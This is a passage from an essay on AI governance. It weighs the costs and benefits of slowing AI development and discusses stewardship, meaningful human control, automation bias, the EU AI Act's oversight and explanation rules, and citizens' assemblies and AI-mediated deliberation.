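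A trial in one office cannot show what happens after every city has stopped training caseworkers, or reveal a harm that takes a generation to appear, as happened in the German forests. Averages are also a doubtful guide when the worst outcome is catastrophic. Hans Jonas argued that in such cases people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

### Why saved time fills up

Even if AI arrived slowly, people might not have the time to ask questions about it. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration*, set out to explain why people in modern societies feel rushed although their machines save them so much time. The time someone spends on a kind of task is the number of tasks multiplied by the time each one takes:

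$$T = n \times t.$$

Suppose a woman used to spend 2 hours a day writing 10 letters, at 12 minutes each. With email, each message takes her 6 minutes. She would save an hour a day if she still wrote 10, but writing 40 would take her 4 hours.

Rosa thinks competition increases the number of tasks. Firms and states in modern societies have to keep growing and speeding up just to hold their position, and much the same is true of people with careers. Anyone who takes the saved hour as leisure therefore risks falling behind. Democratic debate suffers most, because people cannot discuss and agree much faster than they used to. Markets and technology change faster than politics, and governments end up reacting to events. Rosa and Leo both describe a lag, but Rosa gives a reason to expect it to grow even if no single technology is to blame.

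Scientists who use AI offer a partial test. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

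This partly fits what Rosa would expect, since faster work at one stage has left many scientists with more waiting at the next. But about a third reported no change in their backlog, and a scientist can have a long list of ideas without living a hurried life. A scientist with thirty hypotheses and time to test three has more to choose from than one with five. Testing Rosa's claim properly would require knowing whether the scientists' working weeks got shorter and what they did with the seven hours. AI gave them more room for judgement if they spent some of that time deciding which hypotheses were worth testing, and less if they ran whichever test the software ranked first.

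If Rosa is right, slowing one technology will not free much time, because competitors will find other ways to get ahead. A rule that binds all competitors works better. When every shop in a town has to close on Sunday, none loses customers to the others that day. The same reasoning applies to the two insurers that would both prefer not to delegate.

Rosa also notes that some slowing down serves acceleration, as when a manager spends a week in a monastery so she can work harder afterwards. Anthropic's 14-day wait could also serve acceleration if its main effect is to let the next model go ahead with fewer problems. That would make the model safer without giving the public more say in it.

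### What delay costs

Amodei (2026) supports pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he also feels the harm that delay can do. He writes that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing down the most capable systems will mean that more people die before a cure arrives. Delay could also postpone higher incomes, which would increase many people's agency, since people with more money can usually do more of what they want.

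Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about AI, has tried to calculate how long a delay is worth its cost. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, which has a probability of $x$, everyone dies at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

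$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The model becomes more useful when waiting can make the launch safer. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate now and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after success. The risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$ as safety research advances, so that after $t$ years it is $p_0 e^{-rt}$. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch takes place after

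$$t^* = \frac{1}{r} \ln\!\left(\frac{p_0 (m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

years, or at once if this is negative. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | About 8 months |
| 50% | About 2.6 years |
| 90% | About 1.3 years |

The faster safety research progresses, the shorter a delay needs to be, but waiting achieves little if the research is barely progressing. The rate $r$ also depends on what people do with the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because developers and governments can change them. For example, a company would raise $r$ by moving its engineers to safety work during a pause and lower it by sending them home.

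Bostrom also builds models in which safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, it is often best to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He adds that the models alone do not justify any policy.

All of these models leave out people's say over their own lives. One could try to include it with the weights that Bostrom uses for quality of life. If a year is worth $q_0$ now and $q_1$ after a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model is

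$$x = 1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}.$$

If someone values a year in which AI makes all her important decisions at a tenth of an ordinary year, the limit on acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 71%, because 1,400 years is so long. She would have to value those years at less than a thirty-fifth of ordinary ones before a perfectly safe launch came out worse than not launching in the model. People who would not give up self-government for any number of years treat it as a constraint, which a lower quality weight cannot represent.

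In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model does not reflect what people want. He notes that it counts only people alive today, although many of them care about future generations, and that some versions favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk when safety research makes so little progress that waiting gains nothing. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

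Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only one moral perspective and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for what he chose to publish first. The objection about consent is more important, because it holds even if every number in the model is correct. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life.

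But delay also raises a problem of consent. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, and a majority of healthy people could vote to make them wait. That vote is as final as a failed launch for anyone who dies during the delay, but everyone else could vote again later, which they could not do after a failed launch.

These drawbacks apply to slowing the most powerful systems, not to every kind of slowing. For example, a city can delay software for sorting job applications without delaying a cure for cancer.

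### Rivals, incumbents and idle time

A country that slows down alone may fall behind one that does not. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work, and they may come to rely on it less. An international agreement would address the problem better. But Bostrom warns that if countries enforced one loosely, research might continue in secret or in the least cooperative states, and that strict enforcement might require powers that could eventually lead to a totalitarian system. Such a system would also take away people's agency.

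He considers it less risky for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and it can't become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. The slowdown would also be short, since he estimates that any lead is now only a few months.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. He finds pacing more promising because governments could adjust the speed to what institutions can absorb. But he says nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, which lets its supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

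Rules that slow everyone can still favour the companies already ahead. If getting a new model approved cost $50 million in tests and legal fees, a company worth hundreds of billions would barely notice, but a start-up might give up. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period. Investors may have expected the plan to protect the company from competitors, or may have been relieved that it was no stricter. If rules drive out smaller companies, a few large ones will set the objectives of the assistants that nearly everyone uses, and people who dislike those objectives will have fewer alternatives.

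Institutions may also waste the time a slowdown gives them. More than three and a half years after the 2023 letter, Congress has not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect progress on any of the AI bills then before them or on Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. By December there were three detailed bills. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said recent AI incidents and a growing number of expert warnings made it urgent. Visible incidents therefore seem to have done more to get bills written than three years of waiting, much as Collingridge would have predicted. But AI kept advancing during that time, so nobody has yet seen what legislators would do with a real pause.

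### When delay gives people more say

These arguments suggest five conditions. A delay will probably increase people's agency or autonomy if it meets all of them, and will probably just postpone things if it meets none.

1. The change would be hard to undo, so that trying it everywhere and reversing it later is not a real option.
2. People can learn something while they wait, from a trial, a comparison or tests on the finished system.
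3. Those affected can use what they learn to alter or stop the plan, and somebody has the authority to act on their objections.
4. The delay binds competitors too, or costs so little that a person or firm can afford to wait alone.
5. The people who would lose most by waiting can get an exemption.

A bank that wants to automate its lending could meet most of these conditions by running a trial in a few branches. It would keep the loan officers in its other branches until it had the results, and publish the refusals so that customers could challenge them. It might need a regulator to hold its competitors to the same timetable. The nurse can meet the conditions more easily, because a week's delay won't put her behind anyone else. She can spend that week with a ward manager before she lets her assistant book the courses.

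The exemption matters because a delay can take agency away from people who already benefit from AI. If the United States had held back all chatbots until their effect on schools was clear, Hannah Alice Simon, the blind student who learned mathematics with ChatGPT, might have dropped the subject.

For superintelligence, the first condition is easily met, since nobody could undo an extinction or a permanent loss of control. The second favours a late pause, because researchers cannot test a system that does not exist. But a late pause works only if companies that have built such a system don't use it, and they would be under great pressure to do so before their rivals. People who think this pressure is too strong to resist have good reason to stop the research instead, while a delay is still possible. The research can continue, in the view of those who trust a law like the SAFE AI Act to stop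 companies from using a finished system, although most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

Slowing down prolongs the harm when a feed already runs on a poor objective. For example, Meta's survey-trained model matched videos to viewers' interests much better than its old rules had. A law requiring a 90-day wait before every change to a ranking system would have delayed that improvement.

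## What would it mean for humans to be stewards of AI?

Supporters of stewardship want humans to look after the AI systems people already use, as a trustee looks after somebody else's property. A law that delays new systems does not settle who should look after existing ones.

Suppose a woman manages her nephew's inheritance until he turns 18. She controls the money, but unlike an owner, she may not spend it on herself. The nephew is a user when he draws pocket money from the account, and a bank manager who checks that the clerks follow procedure is a supervisor. Of the three, only the aunt has to decide what the money is for, and she will have to account to her nephew for how she used it.

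In a hospital that uses AI for triage, the vendor owns the software, nurses use its scores, and a technician supervises it by checking that it works as specified. A steward would also ask whether the hospital should be scoring these patients at all, and would owe the patients an answer.

### The technology, the decision and the practice

People can be stewards of the technology, of particular decisions, or of practices where AI is used, such as teaching, medicine and friendship. Stewards of the technology decide which systems companies may build and for what purposes. A steward of a decision is responsible for one result, such as a refused loan. Stewards of a practice maintain the skills and relationships that make it worth having. A hospital could test its diagnostic software thoroughly and have a senior doctor check every result, but if no junior doctor learns to diagnose, it will have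 nobody to replace her when she retires.

In *Care at the Edge of Automation*, Rousse (2025), a philosopher who draws on the nursing expert Patricia Benner, argues that people cannot properly look after what matters to them if they only try to optimise or control it. Friendships break down when friends manage them as a series of transactions, and medicine fails when doctors see a patient as a set of biochemical readings. Care can still include optimisation. A nurse who cares about her patients will want the ward's infection rate to be as low as possible, and a target may help. But she cannot use the target to decide whether to sit with a frightened patient or start her next task.

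Looking after a practice does not require banning AI from it. Boyd reports that Jennifer Frey, a philosopher at the University of Tulsa, found that students in her honours college almost never used AI to cheat, because they felt that their humanity was at stake in their education. This is weak evidence, since honours students are unusually keen and Frey was judging her own college. Still, a steward of teaching would do well to ask why students want to skip the work, as well as how to catch those who cheat.

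### Jonas: power creates a duty

Hans Jonas gave the best-known philosophical argument for such duties in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979. It goes roughly like this:

1. Human action used to affect mainly people who lived nearby and at the same time, so ethics could concentrate on how neighbours treat one another.
2. Modern technology gives people the power to do lasting damage to nature and to those who are not yet born.
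3. Anyone with power over something valuable and vulnerable has a duty to look after it. Jonas's model is a newborn baby, whose helplessness is enough to oblige the adults around it.
4. This duty does not depend on getting anything back. Future people can do nothing for those alive now, who must still leave them a world where they can live as responsible human beings.
5. The power to act grows faster than the ability to foresee the results. Where humanity's future is at stake, people should therefore give bad forecasts more weight than good ones.

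The third premise needs the word "valuable" because someone can have power over a thing without having a duty to it, as a gardener does with weeds. Jonas tried to ground value in nature, arguing that living things have purposes and that having purposes is good in itself. Many philosophers reject this step from facts to values. But anyone who already believes that present and future people matter can accept the duty without Jonas's argument.

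Jonas defended the fifth step by comparing technology to a wager. He argued that people may gamble with their own goods, and sometimes have to risk those of others, but may never stake the existence of humanity, because people can live without the greatest benefits a technology promises but nobody would be left to recover from the worst outcome. In an essay quoted in *The Philosophy of Technology*, he also described technology as a movement that "propels itself" towards one novelty after another, so people may not get a second chance to change course.

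Critics object that extra weight for bad forecasts ignores the harms of inaction. Suppose a hospital misses 50 cancers a year. New software has a 90% chance of cutting this to 30 and a 10% chance of raising it to 100. On average, it would prevent $0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 50 = 13$ missed cancers a year. Now suppose that the managers count each additional missed cancer $k$ times as heavily as a prevented one. They will reject the software if

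$$18 - 5k < 0,$$

which is true whenever $k$ is above 3.6. But a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed under the old system is just as ill as one whose cancer the software misses, and it is hard to see why she should count for less.

Jonas could reply that his rule covers only gambles with humanity's future, and a hospital's choice of software isn't one. That answers the example, but it also means the rule doesn't apply to most decisions about AI. Where it does apply, as with superintelligence, holding back might also end in catastrophe, for instance if only a very capable AI could have stopped a pandemic. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this point about precaution in general in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If even doing nothing carries grave risks, a rule against taking such risks forbids every option, and people have to compare probabilities after all.

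Jonas's own example of a baby is also a reason not to treat inaction as safe, since a baby dies if the adults around it do nothing. If power over the vulnerable creates a duty, a company that could help sick people has some duty to help them, as well as a duty not to endanger everyone else.

### When is somebody in control?

A steward can do little for a system she cannot control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but without a detailed account of what the phrase means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give an account that also covers civilian technology. They argue that a human's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

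The first is tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on them. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To establish tracking, one therefore has to consider what a system would do if the facts or the reasons were different, as well as whether its results are good.

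The second condition is tracing. At least one person who helps design or use the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody meets the condition.

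A person can be in control of a system without being present when it acts. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choices at the moment of the crash, but he is still responsible for it because he chose to drink. Similarly, the person responsible for a system's action may be whoever approved the system years earlier.

An Austrian welfare case shows how the two conditions work. The policy scholar Ben Green discusses it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Austria's employment service developed an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. The service meant to concentrate costly help, such as training, on the middle group. Caseworkers could override the result.

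Maria and Lukas are hypothetical jobseekers. Training would raise the chance of finding work from 20% to 45% for Maria, who is 52, and from 50% to 55% for Lukas, who is 35. The algorithm puts Maria in the bottom group and Lukas in the middle one, so he gets the training, although it would raise her chance by five times as much.

If training is meant to help people who would benefit from it, the algorithm fails the tracking condition. Maria's score would be the same even if the course were certain to get her a job, because the algorithm predicts her chances without estimating how much the course would improve them. The algorithm may also fail the tracing condition. Her caseworker knows that she will complain to him, but he may not know what the score leaves out. The statistician knows, but assumes that the caseworker will correct for it. The service could fix both problems by estimating the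 benefit of training for each person, and by having the director who approves the algorithm learn its limits and answer for its results.

But suppose the minister wants training to go to people who will probably find work anyway, because this makes the programme look successful. The algorithm would then track her reasons fairly well. If she understood how it worked and accepted responsibility for it, both conditions would hold and Maria would still go without training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that having control over a decision does not make it a good one. They say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is culpable for that reason.

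### Signing off without judging

Armies that use AI to find targets usually keep a person in the chain of decisions. Boyd mentions Israel's Lavender system, used in Gaza in 2023, and America's Maven, used in Iran in 2026. Both reportedly made targeting much faster, and in both a person chose whether to fire. But news reports suggest that Maven's operators have far too little time to verify the information behind a recommendation. The person becomes what Boyd calls a "button-pusher", while the algorithm in effect sets the acceptable risk.

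Boyd asks who can answer for such a decision, and doubts that a low error rate would remove the problem. Tracing partly answers this question. If a commander sets a pace at which nobody could check the targets, responsibility traces back to the commander more than to the operator, so an inquiry that questioned only the operator would be incomplete.

Green thinks something similar happens across government. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee public algorithms, and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do this. Research suggests they can't do so reliably. The requirement then makes matters worse. It legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm and point to the human who has the last word. It also shifts blame to front-line staff for faults that vendors and senior officials built in. Maria's caseworker would have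 to explain a decision he had little chance of improving.

Workload is one reason for this. Green told the Financial Times that people who review automated bans on Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each, however competent she was.

Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. The largest involved 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that these professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), advice from the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. Correcting the system therefore helped more than relying on people to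 notice that it was unfair, which did not prevent discrimination.

Doctors have similar difficulties. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound advice. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of bad advice, but it did not eliminate it.

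Experience gives doctors some protection against AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures can't be applied to ordinary clinics. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The doctors with the most to gain from AI may therefore be the least able to catch its mistakes.

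Green's conclusion would be too strong if it meant that human review is useless, since the veteran radiologists got nearly half of the images right even with bad advice. Better design can also help. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a green, amber or red light for each case, and their reasoning scored significantly higher. But the light was based on the average rating from three other AI models, so the doctors were partly relying on AI to check ChatGPT. If all the models shared a mistake, the light could be green when it should be red.

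The type of task also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't consistently help. Some explanations increase trust in wrong advice. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute, but a caseworker who doubts a two-year forecast about a jobseeker would have to wait two years to check it.

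Reviewers also cannot correct mistakes they never see. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 40 are wrong, and sends the 50 it is least sure of to a person. If it is confident in 30 of the wrong decisions, it won't send them, and even a perfect reviewer can correct only the other 10. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, draws attention to this problem. Its experiment covered only one task and one model and did not test reviewers, but the arithmetic here doesn't depend on its results.

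All this evidence shares a weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI at work. A real banker can phone an applicant or ask a colleague, and she may lose her job over a bad decision, but she may also be tired and behind on her targets. Her checking could therefore be better or worse than in an experiment.

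### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into law, but the main rule does not apply yet. The rule, published online by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on automated advice.

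These provisions cover part of what meaningful control requires. An overseer who understands the system could help to satisfy the tracing condition, if she also knows that she is answerable for it. But her power to override single results does not make the system track the right reasons, and the article does not require her to question its goal. The duty to keep her aware of over-reliance also looks weak given the trial in Pakistan, where doctors were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training. A strict regulator might read "effectively" as requiring proof that overseers catch mistakes, but the article specifies no such test. Another article of the Act requires organisations to give overseers training, authority and support, but sets no minimum time for each case.

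The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, border control and asylum. If each reviewer independently misses 40% of false matches, both will miss 16%. But if they miss the same ones because both trust the system, both will still miss 40%.

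Article 14 was due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending regulation signed that July, which appears on EUR-Lex, postponed it. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices
- 2 August 2030 at the latest for older systems intended for public authorities

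Other older systems come under the rules only if their designs change significantly. A bank could therefore install lending software in November 2027 and keep it for years without having to meet Article 14. The Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements, including oversight, for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

### Who appoints the stewards?

Few people who call themselves stewards of AI work under limits like those on an aunt who manages her nephew's inheritance. A will may have appointed her, a court can remove her, and her power ends when he turns eighteen. The companies that build the leading AI models decide what those models will refuse to do, and customers who dislike the result can use another company's model. But a jobseeker cannot choose which model the employment service uses to assess her.

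Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track. They allow that these could be the reasons of designers, operators, legislators or others, depending on the circumstances. In the Austrian example, somebody has to choose between the minister's wish for good figures and Maria's interest in a course that would help her. That choice is political, though a theory of control can clarify it.

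Jonas's model makes the danger of paternalism worse, since a baby cannot appoint or dismiss its parents. Jonas doubted that democracies would make large sacrifices for the future, and considered whether a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might do better. Someone has to act for future people without their consent, because they cannot give it, but that does not excuse a steward who treats living adults as infants, since they can consent.

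Experts who look after a practice can also be paternalistic. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, about 90% of American doctors said they preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Many no doubt believed they were being kind. In 1979, a similar survey found that 97% preferred to tell patients. If the doctors of 1961 had written the rules for a medical AI, it might have hidden diagnoses from patients on principle. Practitioners know things that patients don't, but they need to answer to patients as well as to one another.

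Boyd says that the Council on AI Ethics does not presuppose one vision of human flourishing. But the council opposes merging people with machines, an idea Sam Altman of OpenAI has written about with enthusiasm. Suppose an adult wants a brain implant that connects her to an AI system. If a steward forbade it to protect her humanity, the steward would be choosing her ends for her. Requiring the company to disclose the risks and guarantee that surgeons could remove the implant would instead protect her ability to change her mind.

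This suggests that a steward protects people's autonomy, while a paternalist decides which ends they should have. The aunt is still a steward if she refuses to buy her nephew a motorcycle when he is 12, but not if she keeps his money from him at 18 because she disapproves of art school. The distinction is less clear when someone's choice would weaken their own autonomy, for example if a lonely man chose an AI companion that might isolate him from everyone who could disagree with it. Even then, a steward could try a warning or a pause before a ban.

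Green proposes that institutions, rather than individual overseers, should be relied on to oversee government algorithms. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and give evidence that any planned human review will work. The public would then have to review and approve the proposal before the agency could use the algorithm. This puts the burden on the officials who choose the system, and would have forced the Austrian service to explain why jobseekers' chances of finding work should decide who gets training.

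Public approval also has a weakness. Most voters are not looking for work, so they might approve a cheap system that serves Maria badly. She and other jobseekers would need some power that does not depend on winning a majority, such as seats on the body that reviews the algorithm or a right to appeal against its scores.

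## Can institutions be designed so that optimisation serves human purposes?

A seat on a review body or a right of appeal would give Maria, the Austrian jobseeker, some say over an algorithm she cannot choose. Both are examples of institutional design, which means shaping rules, rights, offices and procedures so that people who follow them produce acceptable results. People who accept the critics' worries but want to keep optimisation usually put their hopes here. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

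1. An optimising system pursues whatever objective people give it.
2. It takes away people's say when a few people fix the objective, nobody else can see it, and those it affects have no good way to contest it.
3. All three are facts about the institution that runs the system, and people can change institutions.
4. They can therefore keep the benefits of optimisation without losing their say.

X's ranking fits the second step well. A few employees chose the weight of a reply, outsiders could not see that weight until 2023, and a reader who disliked the result could do little except leave, though the mathematics of optimisation required none of these arrangements.

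But the second step is incomplete, because value capture does not require a hidden or imposed objective. A walking club could vote openly for a target of 10,000 steps, let any member challenge it, and still have members pacing their kitchens at night to reach it. The argument is more convincing about bad objectives and lost influence than about people who come to love a score or stop using their judgement.

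### Letting the public set the objective

The public changed the aims of the algorithm that allocates kidneys for transplant in the United States. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the system in the early 2000s considered how long patients had waited and how many extra years they could expect to live. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The system still ranks patients, but by criteria that the people affected helped to choose. The process took 20 years, which the paper names as one serious drawback.

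Citizens' assemblies are much quicker. They bring together randomly selected members of the public to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes one that met in French-speaking Switzerland for four days over two weekends in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend. They drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting the draw because the volunteers were more educated than the other respondents. They could not adjust for whatever else distinguished the 2.5% of invited people who volunteered.

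The 40 citizens made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. They also asked that everyone remain free to choose whether to use AI. The proposals are not binding. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly in Britain, which could at least raise an issue again if the government ignored its first recommendations.

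AI might make such discussions cheaper. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of up to five, each person wrote their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statement. People wrote criticisms of it, and the machine revised it.

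Suppose two people want to lower the voting age for all elections, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to lower it for local elections only. The other four all rank the local option second. It wins because it beats each of the other options by three votes to two, even though it is only one person's first choice.

The researchers tested the machine with more than 5,700 people. Just over 56% preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The lead was modest, but the machine took seconds while the human mediators took minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and once the machine had received the criticisms, it gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group.

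However, the participants never spoke to one another, and the machine did not check whether what they wrote was true. The machine itself optimises for predicted endorsement, a proxy for the agreement people might reach by discussing a question well. A bland statement can score highly on this proxy. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports an objection from the critic Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

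For larger groups, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more stages. Residents could check each stage, which is an advantage over one enormous summary. But whoever arranges the seating could affect the result. If 100 residents share an unusual view and one of them sits at each table, the view may not appear in any table's statement, whereas if they fill ten tables, it will appear in ten.

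*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which people are absent from most of the discussion. On a public website, an AI agent interviews its user and then deliberates on her behalf, often without telling her first. She can correct it afterwards, and a weekly email shows her something it has said in her name. The agents' opinions were rather alike. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

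Only 33 of the opinions came from interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. Still, the pattern suggests that the model's view of a topic was replacing the user's. Even a perfectly accurate agent would leave its user without the experience of hearing an objection and changing her mind. Chwalisz and colleagues think assemblies are valuable partly because they give people practice in doing this. They favour AI that translates between participants or points out an objection the group has missed, and warn against AI that argues in participants' place.

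OpenAI has come closer than most companies to letting the public influence an AI system's objectives. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that applied the company's published rules. OpenAI changed some rules in response and rejected other changes. The survey was useful, but participants ranked the answers individually, and OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the results and made the final decisions. It did not show participants the resulting proposals to see whether they approved.

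### Reasons, review and appeal

Automated refusals can affect anyone, including the many people who will never sit in an assembly. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

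Two rulings by the EU's highest court have strengthened these rights. In 2023 the court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a bank cannot avoid the law by having a clerk sign off on every result. The 2025 case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the firm had used and how, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough.

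The law may still change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Governments were still revising the text in late May (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

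Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right for people to receive "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22, it clearly covers decisions in which a human took a real part. The right took effect in August 2026, but FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain, and a court may have to settle the point.

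These rights are best at exposing mistakes in a person's data and do less to fix a bad objective. If Maria asks why she did not get the training course, the employment service can truthfully answer that her age lowered her score, and she still won't get the course. An appeal would help her more if the appeal body could question the rule as well as its application. The service could also publish how many people make the same complaint, since 400 complaints about age would be hard to dismiss as an isolated case.

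### Measures that people can retire

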